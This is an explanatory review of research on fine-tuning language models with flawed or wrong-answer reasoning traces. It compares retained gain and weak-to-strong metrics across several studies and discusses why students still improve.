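# Do strong models learn or discard the errors in flawed reasoning traces?

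## Flawed reasoning traces and how their effect on a student is measured

Developers often train a language model on worked solutions written by another model or a person. Each solution contains a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, which consists of the intermediate steps before the final answer. The model being trained is the student. The supervisor is the source of the traces, labels or rewards, and a supervisor that is a model writing traces is called a teacher.

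Because teacher models make mistakes, researchers usually throw away every trace whose final answer is wrong, a filter that *Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes as standard practice. Yet in the experiments of *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025), some students improved even when trained only on the traces that this filter rejects. A student can gain from a flawed trace and still pick up the flaw. A student absorbs an error if it makes that error more often after training, and discards the error if it does not.

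### Four versions of one trace

Suppose Maya buys four pens at 3 dollars each and a notebook for 5 dollars, and pays with a 20-dollar note. How much change does she get? A clean trace reads 4 × 3 = 12, then 12 + 5 = 17, then 20 − 17 = 3. Here are four flawed traces.

| Version | Steps | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Local error | 4 × 3 = 13. 12 + 5 = 17. 20 − 17 = 3. | 3 |
| Carried error | 4 × 3 = 13. 13 + 5 = 18. 20 − 18 = 2. | 2 |
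| Shuffled steps | 20 − 17 = 3. 4 × 3 = 12. 12 + 5 = 17. | 3 |
| Right answer, invalid steps | 20 − 5 = 15. Maya bought 5 things. 15 ÷ 5 = 3. | 3 |

A local error stays in one step, while a carried error affects everything after it. Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, produced both kinds with a program that writes out its own arithmetic. For local errors, which they called static noise, they altered digits after the program had finished the trace. For carried errors, which they called dynamic noise, they altered a number while the program was still running, so the later steps computed with the wrong number. In the shuffled version, every line is true, but the trace uses the total of 17 before working it out. In the last version, the arithmetic is also true line by line, but the method makes no sense and reaches 3 by coincidence.

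A program that compares final answers would reject only the carried error. The other three traces would pass as correct.

A real trace can be wrong without containing any false arithmetic. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) gives an example from a weak model. In the problem, Bob has 10 roommates and John has five more than twice as many, so John has 25. The model overlooked the word "twice", so it left out the doubling step and wrote 10 + 5 = 15, which made its answer wrong.

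### What "incorrect" means from paper to paper

Most studies sort traces by the final answer alone. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, had a small model write 16 traces for each of 3,000 mathematics problems and checked the answers with a program, which left 22,222 correct traces and 25,778 incorrect ones. The incorrect set mixes traces that made one mistake near the end with traces that were wrong from the first line. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, used the same rule, but also prompted a model to write a separate set of completely flawed traces, full of made-up formulas and false lemmas. Both sets end in wrong answers but are very different training material.

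Other authors make the flaws themselves. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained students on wrong-answer traces and, separately, on correct traces that they had damaged by replacing digits with random ones, removing words such as "wait", or shuffling, deleting or inserting whole steps. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) reverses the common usage by calling a trace incorrect when its intermediate steps are wrong but its final answer is correct. Maya's trace with the local error would therefore be incorrect under this definition but correct for Yu and colleagues. Readers need to know which kind of trace the student saw to interpret a claim that incorrect traces do little harm.

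Researchers rely on final answers mostly because checking the reasoning takes too much work. Chandra and colleagues explain that nobody can practically read every output of a trained model, so they also score students on final answers. Flawed reasoning can therefore go unnoticed both when the training data is sorted and when the student is graded. This matters because, in the medical audit of *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), the student's answers improved while the share of faulty steps rose.

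### The loss that the student minimizes

Supervised fine-tuning is further training of an existing model to predict given example texts, one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). For a problem *x* and a trace *y* made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the standard loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

*θ* is the student's parameters, and *p* is the probability the student gives to the next token of the trace, given the problem and the earlier tokens. Training adjusts *θ* to lower this sum over all traces in the data set.

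The formula doesn't account for whether a token is correct, so training pushes a student hardest towards the tokens it gives the lowest probability, including errors it would rarely make itself. Suppose a student is good at arithmetic, and after "4 × 3 =" it gives probability 0.95 to "12" and 0.01 to "13". The token adds about 0.05 to the loss if the trace has "12" and about 4.6 if it has "13". Each training step raises the target token's score in proportion to one minus its probability, so the push towards "13" is about twenty times as strong as the push towards "12".

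*Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers usually leave out examples a verifier scored badly because the training objective raises the likelihood of every example, whatever its score. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a less drastic remedy. Some of its training texts contain a wrong first answer followed by a critique and a revision. The method multiplies each token's loss by 0 or 1, and tokens in the wrong answer get 0, so the student still reads them as context for the critique but is not trained to produce them.

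Both precautions assume that students copy what they see. If a student trained on the plain loss makes no more of the teacher's errors than it did before training, the reason must be the kind of error, what the student already knew, or how briefly it trained, and not the loss.

### Four comparisons

A score for a student trained on flawed traces means little alone. Studies set it against four others.

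Comparing the trained student's score with its score before training shows whether the flawed traces helped at all. Comparing it with the score of the same student trained on clean traces shows how much the flaws lowered it, and comparing it with the teacher's score shows whether the student has surpassed the teacher. The last comparison is with the same student trained by reinforcement learning, in which the student writes its own attempts, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This method uses no flawed demonstrations, so many authors treat the result as a ceiling on what the student could do.

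Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, report all four in one experiment. Their student was a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, and their teacher was a related model with 0.5 billion. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the student scored 60.2 percent before training and the teacher scored 32.2. The student reached 70.4 when trained on LIMO, a small curated set of traces, and 80.2 with reinforcement learning. When trained on everything the teacher wrote, right and wrong, it scored 52.0. That is about 8 points below its score before training, but the run would look like a success if compared only with the teacher, which scored almost 20 points lower.

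### Retained gain

The most useful single number for this subject is the retained gain, the improvement from flawed traces divided by the improvement from clean ones:

$$\text{retained gain} = \frac{\text{flawed} - \text{before}}{\text{clean} - \text{before}}$$

Suppose a student scores 40 percent before training, 60 after training on clean traces and 55 after training on flawed traces. The flawed traces raised its score by 15 points and the clean ones by 20, so the retained gain is 15 ÷ 20, or 75 percent. A report could also truthfully say that the student trained on flawed traces reached 92 percent of the accuracy of the one trained on clean traces (55 ÷ 60). This makes the flawed traces look much better because it includes the 40 points the student had before training.

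The problem grows when training adds little. For example, a student might start at 58 percent accuracy and reach 60 percent after training on clean traces but 58.5 percent after training on flawed ones. The flawed traces give a result 1.5 points lower, which is 97.5 percent of the accuracy from clean traces but only a quarter of the gain.

Yu and colleagues report both ratios for their mathematics benchmarks. Students trained on wrong-answer traces reached 97.7 percent of the accuracy and 94.7 percent of the gain of students trained on right-answer traces. The ratios are close because training helped a great deal; together they imply that it produced roughly two fifths of the right-answer students' accuracy. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, with their smallest student and one of the two losses they tried, the scores were 14.4 before training, 15.7 after right-answer traces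 and 14.7 after wrong-answer traces. The two trained students differ by one point, but the retained gain is 23 percent.

The experiment of Li and colleagues shows that the retained gain depends on the starting score. Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, their student scored 66.3 percent after training on correct traces and 63.1 percent after training on wrong-answer traces. They give 56.7 percent as the average before training, so the wrong-answer traces retained 67 percent of the gain from correct ones. But the four separate scores they list for the untrained student average 54.2 percent, which makes the retained gain 73 percent. The student trained on wrong-answer traces therefore missed between a quarter and a third of the benefit, while the abstract gives only the 3.2-point gap between the two trained scores.

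Even that range is uncertain. Most of the gap comes from one benchmark, the 2024 AIME contest, where the student scored 40 percent after training on correct traces and 30 percent after training on wrong-answer ones. The contest has 30 questions, so the difference is three questions. The retained gain on the other three benchmarks is 88 percent. Dividing one small difference by another magnifies noise, so a retained gain that depends on a handful of test questions is only a rough guide.

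The ratio is also meaningless when training on correct traces doesn't help the student, although the formula still gives a number. In one run by Yu and colleagues, a student's score on GPQA-Diamond fell from 27.2 to 24.0 after training on *correct* traces, so there was no gain to retain. It is safer to look at all three scores and use the ratio only where training on correct traces clearly helped.

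### Weak-to-strong generalization

Retained gain takes the student's own starting point as its zero. An older measure takes the supervisor's score instead, and it comes from a different worry. In 2023 a team at OpenAI asked how people could supervise models that know more than they do. Since no such models were at hand, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small model in the place of the human supervisor and a large one in the place of the future system. Their procedure had three steps:

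1. Fine-tune a small model on true labels, measure its accuracy (the weak performance), and have it label a fresh set of examples.
2. Fine-tune a large model on those labels, mistakes included, and measure its accuracy (the weak-to-strong performance).
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels and measure that (the strong ceiling).

They then computed the performance gap recovered:

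$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

A value of 0 means the student performed no better than its supervisor, and a value of 1 means the supervisor's mistakes did not lower the student's performance.

This formula leaves out the large model's score before fine-tuning, so a weaker supervisor can make the result look better even when the student's scores stay the same. The invented student from earlier scored 40 before fine-tuning, 60 after training on clean data and 55 after training on flawed data. If its supervisor scored 50, the gap recovered is 5 out of 10, or 50 percent. If the supervisor scored only 30, it is 25 out of 30, or 83 percent. The retained gain is 75 percent in both cases.

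Yuan and colleagues use the same formula, with the student trained by reinforcement learning as the ceiling, and call the result the reasoning gap recovered. For the run in which their student dropped from 60.2 to 52.0, the reasoning gap recovered is 41 percent. If the LIMO traces are used in place of clean ones, the retained gain for that run is about minus 80 percent.

Burns and colleagues saw two things that a strong student might do with weak labels. It might learn to predict what the supervisor would say, including the errors, since the loss trains it to do that. Or the labels might only show it which task to perform, and it would then use abilities from its earlier training. The second process is elicitation rather than teaching. Their strong students usually beat their supervisors, which plain imitation would not produce. With unlimited data, though, they expected fine-tuning on weak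 labels to end in perfect imitation and a recovered gap of zero, so the outcome depends on stopping well before that point.

To tell imitation from elicitation, they also measured agreement, the fraction of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer, including separately on the questions the supervisor gets wrong. This shows more directly than any accuracy score whether the student absorbs or discards errors, though a student can share a wrong answer with its supervisor without having learned it from the supervisor. A full test also needs the student's error rate before training.

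The authors named two ways in which the analogy might be too optimistic. A future model will probably represent human errors very well, while a large model today may have no existing representation of a small model's errors, so copying the supervisor may become easier than it was in their experiments. Today's models have also read plenty of human-level work during pretraining, which may make human-level ability unusually easy to draw out.

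Their tasks were sentence classification, chess moves and predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, where the weak supervisor provides little more than a label for each example. Yang and colleagues applied the set-up to maths problems with written steps. They split a training set in half, fine-tuned the weak model on the worked solutions in one half, and gave the strong model only the questions from the other half and the weak model's solutions to them. The strong model is therefore trained on full reasoning for each problem, and it can learn the weak model's method without its answer, or reach the same answer by a different method.

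## Training on traces that end in a wrong answer

If a student model can learn a teacher's method without its answer, the wrong-answer traces that developers usually discard should still be useful for training. Three research groups measured how useful by training one copy of a student on a teacher's traces with correct final answers and another copy on those with wrong ones. In some experiments, the wrong-answer traces produced nearly all of the gain that the correct-answer traces did, and in others they produced less than half.

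### Long traces from a reasoning model

Li and colleagues used QwQ-32B-Preview as the teacher. It writes long solutions in which it rechecks steps, backtracks and tries other approaches. The student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, has the same developer and number of parameters but writes short, direct solutions. The teacher attempted hard competition problems, and the researchers trained the student on 4,618 traces with correct answers in one run and about as many with wrong answers in the other.

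| Benchmark | Before training | Correct traces | Wrong-answer traces | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 problems) | 84.8 | 89.2 | 88.6 | 86% |
| AMC 2023 | 67.5 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 100% |
| OlympiadBench | 47.6 | 58.5 | 56.1 | 78% |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 57% |

About two thirds of the gain remains when measured from the paper's starting average of 56.7. Three AIME problems account for 2.5 points of the 3.2-point gap between the two students.

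The paper doesn't say whether the gap would survive a second training run, and its conference version, *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), states that training was done only once. Results from the same student trained on larger sets of correct traces from the same teacher give some idea of the noise. The student averaged 64.0 on these four benchmarks with 7,000 correct traces and 62.0 with 17,000, some of them on programming. The wrong-answer student's 63.1 falls between the two, so swapping one set of correct traces for another moved the score about as much as swapping correct traces for wrong ones. Measured against the 7,000-trace run, and from the same starting average of 56.7, the wrong-answer student would retain about 88 percent of the gain.

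Li and colleagues saw a much larger effect when they trained the student on the short solutions that come with the problem collection. The student's average score fell from 54.2 (the mean of the scores in the table) to 43.8, 19 points below its average after training on long traces with wrong answers.

### Human-written, correct and wrong traces

Chandra and colleagues made the comparison with human-written solutions a main part of their design. Their teacher for most runs was Google's Gemma-2-27B-IT, which wrote 64 solutions to each problem. When a problem had both correct and wrong solutions, they picked one of each at random. The students were much smaller than the one Li and colleagues used, and two of the three were far worse at maths.

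They used four tasks. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, and GSM8K contains word problems for schoolchildren. MBPP contains short Python programming problems, and a wrong trace there is a program that compiles but fails a test. In Countdown, the model must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can reach 57 from 50, 42, 63 and 86 with (86 − 50) + 63 − 42. No human-written solutions exist for Countdown.

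The table gives the percentage of test problems solved. The first column gives the untrained student's scores without and with four worked examples in the prompt. The authors don't report these scores for MBPP.

| Task | Student | Before (no examples / four examples) | Human-written | Wrong-answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Gemma-2-2B | 12 / 17 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 13 / 19 | 19 | 23 | 22 |
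| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53 / 35 | 56 | 53 | 52 |
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 9 / 25 | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 4 / 39 | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 69 / 67 | 70 | 69 | 70 |
| MBPP | Gemma-2-2B | – | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| MBPP | Llama-3.1-8B | – | 40 | 43 | 49 |
| MBPP | Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 28 | 45 | 47 |
| Countdown | Gemma-2-2B | 0 / 6 | – | 16 | 36 |
| Countdown | Llama-3.1-8B | 0 / 16 | – | 21 | 38 |
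| Countdown | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 / 9 | – | 18 | 34 |

Training on wrong-answer traces worked better than training on human-written ones in seven of the nine cases where the two can be compared. The exceptions are Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH and GSM8K, where the student was already good and no kind of trace helped much.

The human-written solutions were a weak baseline, though. On MATH, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B scored the same after training on thousands of correct human solutions as they had before training, when given four examples in the prompt. The same is true of Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K.

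Each score is also the student's best on the test problems at any point in ten passes through the training data. Picking the best score raises the result for every condition, and the ranking can change when average scores are used instead. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the average is 15 with wrong-answer traces and 17 with human-written ones. The result for Gemma-2-2B on MATH is more reliable. Repeating the experiment with five random seeds gave 16.2 for human-written, 18.3 for wrong-answer and 22.3 for correct traces, with standard deviations below one point.

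On Countdown, wrong-answer traces helped much less than correct ones. Measured from the students' score of zero without examples, Gemma-2-2B retained 44 percent of the gain, Llama-3.1-8B 55 percent and Qwen2.5-1.5B 53 percent. The score with four examples is arguably a fairer starting point, since it shows what the student could do once it knew the task's format. Measured from there, the students retained only 33, 23 and 36 percent. The starting point matters on MATH too, where Gemma-2-2B, averaged over five seeds, retained 61 percent of the gain measured from the lower score and about 25 percent measured from the higher one.

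### Tens of thousands of traces from a small teacher

The largest comparison gives the highest retained gain. Yu and colleagues collected 22,222 correct and 25,778 wrong traces from Qwen3-4B with extended thinking turned off. They trained four students on each set and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts at every question to reduce noise. They then repeated the experiment with a second loss, which uses each token's probability instead of its logarithm. The scores below are for the standard loss, and the last column gives the retained gain for the second loss.

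| Student | Before training | Correct traces | Wrong-answer traces | Retained gain | Retained gain, second loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 | 97% | 99% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 102% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 | 94% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 | 79% | 95% |

The overall figure of 94.7 percent is therefore representative of most runs, with one clear exception. The retained gain is more reliable here than in the experiment by Li and colleagues because training more than doubled the scores of the two Qwen3 students.

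Yu and colleagues also tested the same students outside mathematics, on general knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro), graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) and programming (LiveCodeBench). With the standard loss, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 27.4 across the three tests before training, 37.3 after training on correct maths traces and 38.9 after training on wrong ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 25.7 to 32.2 with correct traces and 31.3 with wrong ones. With the second loss, the smallest student went from 17.1 to 20.0 with correct traces and 19.1 with wrong ones, so the wrong traces produced only 69 percent of an already small gain.

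These students had all trained on mathematics, but the pattern held when the authors trained the two Qwen3 students on science questions in a separate experiment. The 4B student's average on three non-mathematical benchmarks rose from 23.4 to 37.6 with correct traces and 38.5 with wrong ones. Its mathematics average rose from 19.1 to 44.6 with correct traces and 43.7 with wrong ones.

The 2026 AIME contest took place after all four students were released, so higher scores on it are unlikely to come from fine-tuning that brings out answers to questions they saw in pretraining. The students' average score was 1.3 before training, 5.5 after training on traces with correct answers and 5.6 after training on traces with wrong ones. These scores are very low, but they give no sign that it mattered whether the traces' answers were correct.

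### Adding wrong traces to a few correct ones

In practice, developers usually have to decide whether to add wrong traces to a small set of correct ones, rather than choose between the two. Yu and colleagues took 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 5,120 correct traces and added one, two or five wrong traces for each correct one. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each mixture for 15 passes through the data.

The student averaged 20.4 percent in mathematics when trained on 512 correct traces alone. Adding 2,560 wrong traces raised its average to 26.4 percent. The benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew.

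This doesn't show that the wrong traces are as good as correct ones, because the second student also saw six times as much data. Part of the six-point gain could come from longer training. If the authors kept their usual batch size of 128 traces, the first student received only 60 parameter updates and the second received 360. Two more runs would separate these effects, one with 2,560 extra correct traces and one with the original 512 repeated six times as often. The authors report neither for this comparison.

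The shortage of correct traces was also artificial. The teacher got 46 percent of its answers right, and the researchers set most of the correct traces aside. A developer with a real shortage usually has a teacher that fails most of the time, and that teacher's wrong traces are probably worse than the ones in this experiment.

### Why the retained gains differ

The obvious candidate explanation is how wrong the wrong traces are. Yu and colleagues give an example in which the problem is to multiply the fractions 8/4 × 12/8 × 16/12 and so on up to 2008/2004. The teacher model correctly used the fact that almost everything cancels, but it started one term too late and got 503/2 instead of 502. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their wrong traces are nearly correct in this way and that their conclusion applies best to small slips.

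A failed Countdown trace contains much less for a student to copy. In one example from Chandra and colleagues, the target was 57, and the teacher wrote 63 − 6 = 57 but had no way to make the 6. It then gave 86 − 42 + 50 − 63, which equals 31. Finding the right combination is the entire task in Countdown, so a trace that misses the target has failed at what the student is supposed to learn.

The kind of wrong trace can't explain everything, because the experiments also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the errors.

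A teacher fails more often on hard problems, so a set of wrong traces contains more hard problems than a set of correct ones. If a teacher writes 16 solutions to an easy problem and gets 15 right, then writes 16 to a hard problem and gets one right, the correct set has 15 traces on the easy problem and one on the hard problem. The wrong set has one on the easy problem and 15 on the hard problem. A student trained on the wrong set sees worse answers to harder questions, and the harder questions may make up for some of the damage. In *OpenThoughts*, a project that builds open training data for reasoning models, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) found that selecting questions by difficulty or by the length of a model's response worked better than the filters developers typically use for pretraining data.

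Li and colleagues don't say whether their two sets share problems. Yu and colleagues sorted individual traces, so their sets must differ in this way. Their other results suggest that the choice of problems made little difference to their students. When Qwen3-4B-Base trained only on correct traces, it averaged 43.8 both with 500 problems and up to 128 solutions each, and with 16,000 problems and up to four solutions each. Two larger students gained about as much from a few hundred problems that they could already solve as from 3,000 random ones.

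Chandra and colleagues controlled better for differences between problems on MATH. They had one correct trace for 5,809 of the 7,500 problems and one wrong trace for 6,076, so at least 4,385 problems appear in both sets. Their GSM8K comparison is less even. The teacher produced usable correct traces for 6,913 problems but wrong ones for only 594. The human-written traces cover the same 594 problems as the wrong traces, while the correct traces are a random 594 of the 6,913. The problems the teacher got wrong are presumably harder, which might explain why models trained on wrong traces scored one or two points higher than those trained on correct ones. Using equal-sized sets also leaves out a practical advantage of correct traces, since this teacher produced almost twelve times as many of them.

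Graders sometimes reject correct answers. Li and colleagues graded mathematics by exact matching, which can reject 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2. The other two groups used math-verify, a program that compares mathematical expressions rather than strings of characters but can still misread an answer. Every correct trace mislabelled as wrong improves the set of wrong traces and raises the retained gain.

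None of the three groups reports how often the grader rejected a sound solution. Chandra and colleagues read ten wrong-answer traces from each of two teachers. They classed 13 of the 20 as having minor problems and seven as fully incorrect, and found no sound solutions. With only 20 traces, the true rate could still be as high as about 14 percent. They also read 20 correct-answer traces and found unsound reasoning in six, so the two sets differ less than their labels imply.

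Countdown is the best check on whether mislabelled answers inflate the figures for mathematics, because a program only has to evaluate an expression and compare the result with the target. The retained gain is lowest on Countdown, which fits that explanation. However, wrong traces in Countdown also differ in content from those in mathematics, and no experiment separates the two explanations.

Errors might harm a student model less when they come from a closely related model, whose writing resembles its own. QwQ-32B-Preview and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct are related, and three of the four students that Yu and colleagues used are related to their Qwen teacher. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, retained the least with the standard loss, but with the second loss it retained 95 percent, the same as Qwen2.5-7B.

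Students can learn from the wrong traces of unrelated teachers, which also counts against this explanation. Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a Gemma teacher and two Qwen students, which retained 96 and 99 percent of the gain. Chandra and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B did as well on MATH and GSM8K when trained on wrong traces from Gemma as when trained on correct ones. On Countdown, it retained more than Gemma-2-2B did when both started from zero. A shared model family may still help a little.

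### Open data sets and the answer filter

This matters to developers who publish training data because filtering requires a reference answer, a set of tests or a second model as judge, and it discards traces they have already paid to generate with a teacher model.

Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments on the steps for building a data set of reasoning traces. In each one, they built a set of 31,600 traces, mostly with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it and averaged the student's scores on eight benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science. They tried many versions of answer filtering, using either a model as judge or the answer that most of the teacher's attempts agreed on, but none improved the student's scores significantly.

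This result answers a different question from the comparisons above, because an unfiltered set mixes wrong answers with correct ones, in a proportion that depends on the teacher, while Li, Chandra and Yu and their colleagues trained students only on wrong answers. The filters were also imperfect, since a model acting as judge makes mistakes and a majority vote can discard hard questions on which the teacher's attempts disagree. Harder questions seem to make better training data, so a majority vote could remove useful questions along with errors, and the two effects might cancel. Filtering brought no improvement, so these filters weren't worth using for this student, but the wrong answers may still have done harm.

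The project's releases moved away from strict filtering. The first OpenThoughts set, with 114,000 questions, dropped traces whose answers failed a match or a unit test. The second, with about a million, combined 600,000 verified samples with 200,000 unverified ones from broader sources of mathematics and programming questions. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on the first set scored 29.3 on AIME 2024, and the one trained on the second scored 60.7. The second set was also almost nine times as large and drew on new question sources, so the scores don't isolate the effect of filtering. Still, the larger set produced a much better model despite its 200,000 unverified samples.

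*s1* (2025), another open project, cut a pool of 59,000 samples down to 1,000. Its data experiments vary the quantity, diversity and difficulty of the examples but not the correctness of their answers, so they don't show whether a set that small needs filtering for correctness. Wrong answers could well matter more in a small set than in the larger sets of Guha and colleagues, because each trace makes up a larger share of the training data.

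## What a student gains from a wrong trace

In the larger mathematics experiments, students trained only on wrong-answer traces still got most of the improvement that correct traces gave, so the traces must supply something besides right answers. Researchers have proposed three explanations. The student may learn a way of working, such as splitting a problem into steps and checking them, and apply it to mathematics it already knows. Text written by another model may be easier for it to learn from than text written by people. Or it may learn from the correct steps, since many wrong traces consist mostly of them.

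All three explanations could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions. If training only changes how the student works, it should help even on material the student has mastered and do little for a student without the relevant knowledge. If familiar text matters most, the student should gain most from the traces it was most likely to write itself. If the student learns from the correct steps, the gain should shrink as their share falls, even if the text is familiar.

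### A way of working

Yu and colleagues call their explanation the behavioral hypothesis. They separate the factual knowledge in a trace (mathematical facts, the conditions of the problem, exact calculations) from its reasoning behaviors (splitting the problem into parts, linking the steps, sustaining a long derivation). In their view, training mainly passes on the behaviors, which remain intact when an arithmetic error makes the answer wrong.

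To test this, they had two students attempt about 17,000 problems eight times each and kept, for each student, the problems it solved at least seven times. This left 444 for Qwen3-8B-Base and 643 for Qwen3-14B-Base. They then trained each student on many solutions to its own easy problems, enough to match the amount of text in a comparison set covering 3,000 random problems. The students gained about as much from the easy problems as from the random ones. Learning the answers can't explain the gain, because the students already knew them.

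The experiment provides only indirect evidence about errors, because the authors train on correct traces unless they state otherwise. A student can also learn a new method from a problem it already solves, although easy problems probably offer little opportunity for this.

Their other test does use wrong traces. They scored students on the problems the training traces came from, where a student that memorized wrong answers should do badly. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 13.1 percent of these problems before training, 36.4 percent after training on correct traces and 34.6 percent after training on wrong ones. Training on wrong traces therefore produced 92 percent of the gain from correct ones, even though the student saw a wrong solution to each problem about 26 times on average over three passes through the data.

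This is weaker evidence than it looks. The student trained on correct traces had read right answers to many of these problems and still failed on almost two thirds of them, so it hadn't memorized the answers either. A test that depends on memorization can't show much when neither student memorizes. The scores also don't show how often the remaining wrong answers from the student trained on wrong traces match the teacher's.

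The best evidence that the students already had the ability is in the authors' detailed results, which report the percentage of benchmark problems that each student solved at least once in 16 attempts. The table shows this percentage, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, and the average response length in tokens. All figures are for the standard loss.

| Student | Solved at least once: before / correct / wrong traces | Tokens per response: before / correct / wrong traces |
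|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 50.5 / 57.5 / 56.1 | 909 / 1,567 / 1,624 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 62.8 / 69.6 / 69.5 | 1,382 / 1,497 / 1,495 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.3 / 68.1 / 67.2 | 720 / 1,537 / 1,583 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.3 / 60.7 / 59.8 | 1,075 / 1,536 / 1,536 |

Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base got 19 percent of its attempts right but solved 63 percent of the problems at least once. Training more than doubled the share of correct attempts but raised the share of problems solved at least once by only seven points. Most of the gain therefore came from the student more reliably solving problems it could already solve sometimes, which is elicitation rather than teaching. The 63 percent probably overstates what the student could do before training, because many competition answers are small whole numbers that it could have guessed.

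Correct and wrong traces also changed response length by almost the same amount, as the behavioral hypothesis predicts. But longer responses can't fully explain the accuracy gains. On the MATH benchmark, Qwen3-4B-Base wrote shorter responses after training on wrong traces (890 tokens instead of 1,267), while its accuracy rose from 36 to 76 percent. Models without instruction training often keep writing after they finish a problem, so part of what this model learned may have been to stop and state an answer.

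Li and colleagues approached the question from a different direction and asked how much of the student has to change. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each of the model's weight matrices *W* and trains a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Here *B* has only 64 columns and *A* only 64 rows, so LoRA trains fewer than 5 percent as many parameters as the model has. After training on 7,000 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, the student averaged 65.3 percent on four mathematics benchmarks with LoRA and 64.0 percent with ordinary fine-tuning. With 17,000 traces, it averaged 66.5 percent with LoRA and 62.0 percent with ordinary fine-tuning. On programming, LoRA did worse by 0.9 points with 7,000 traces and 1.7 points with 17,000.

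Earlier studies found that LoRA falls well behind full fine-tuning when a task requires new knowledge. Li and colleagues conclude that long reasoning depends more on learning a pattern than on acquiring knowledge. Their LoRA result fits that conclusion but doesn't establish it, because five percent of a 32-billion-parameter model is still up to 1.6 billion parameters, which leaves plenty of room for new facts. They also didn't repeat the LoRA comparison with wrong traces.

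Yu and colleagues also compared the students' internal activations while the models read identical reference solutions to 128 problems. On a similarity score where 1 means that two sets of activations have the same structure, the students trained on correct and wrong traces scored nearly 1 against each other but only about 0.4 against the untrained model. Both had learned from the same teacher on the same pool of problems, though, so the similarity could come from the teacher's writing style as easily as from its way of reasoning.

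### Familiar text

Chandra and colleagues put more weight on how close a trace is to what the student would write. Their evidence is the training loss before the student has learned anything from the data. This loss is the average surprisal of the tokens in the text, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability the student gives each one. For Gemma-2-2B on MATH, the starting loss was 0.86 on human-written solutions, 0.57 on the teacher's correct traces and 0.58 on its wrong-answer traces.

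Familiar text could help because the standard loss produces the largest updates on improbable tokens. Much of the training on a human-written solution may therefore teach the student the author's wording and notation, leaving less for the mathematics than a model's solution would.

In a test of this, the teacher, Gemma-2-27B-IT, rewrote the human solutions in its own words, keeping the same logical steps and answer. Gemma-2-2B reached 20 percent on MATH when trained on the rewritten solutions, compared with 17 percent on the originals and 23 percent on the teacher's own correct traces. Gemma-2-9B reached 37 percent, compared with 30 percent on the originals and 34 percent on the teacher's traces. In programming, rewriting the human code raised the three students' scores by 6, 5 and 18 points, lifting all three above their scores when trained on wrong-answer programs.

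So rewriting helps, but it is less clear that it helps by making the text more familiar. Familiarity was measured by perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal, which fell only from 3.996 to 3.873. That is a drop in average surprisal of 0.03, or about 2 percent. The gap in starting loss between human and teacher-written solutions is 0.29, so rewriting closed about a tenth of that gap, yet it recovered half of the accuracy gap for the smaller student and more than all of it for the larger one. The comparison is rough because the loss and perplexity figures come from different calculations. A loss of 0.86 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.4, not 4.0.

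Rewriting also changed other things. In the printed example, the human solution ends with the answer in a sentence, while the rewritten version adds a line giving the final answer in exactly the form the test prompt requests and uses more connecting phrases between steps. A student could score higher after learning either of these features, and neither has much effect on average perplexity. Adding only the final line to the human solutions would show how much of the gain comes from the format.

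The experiment helps explain why wrong model-written traces can be better training data than correct human-written ones, but not why students trained on wrong traces do better than they did before training.

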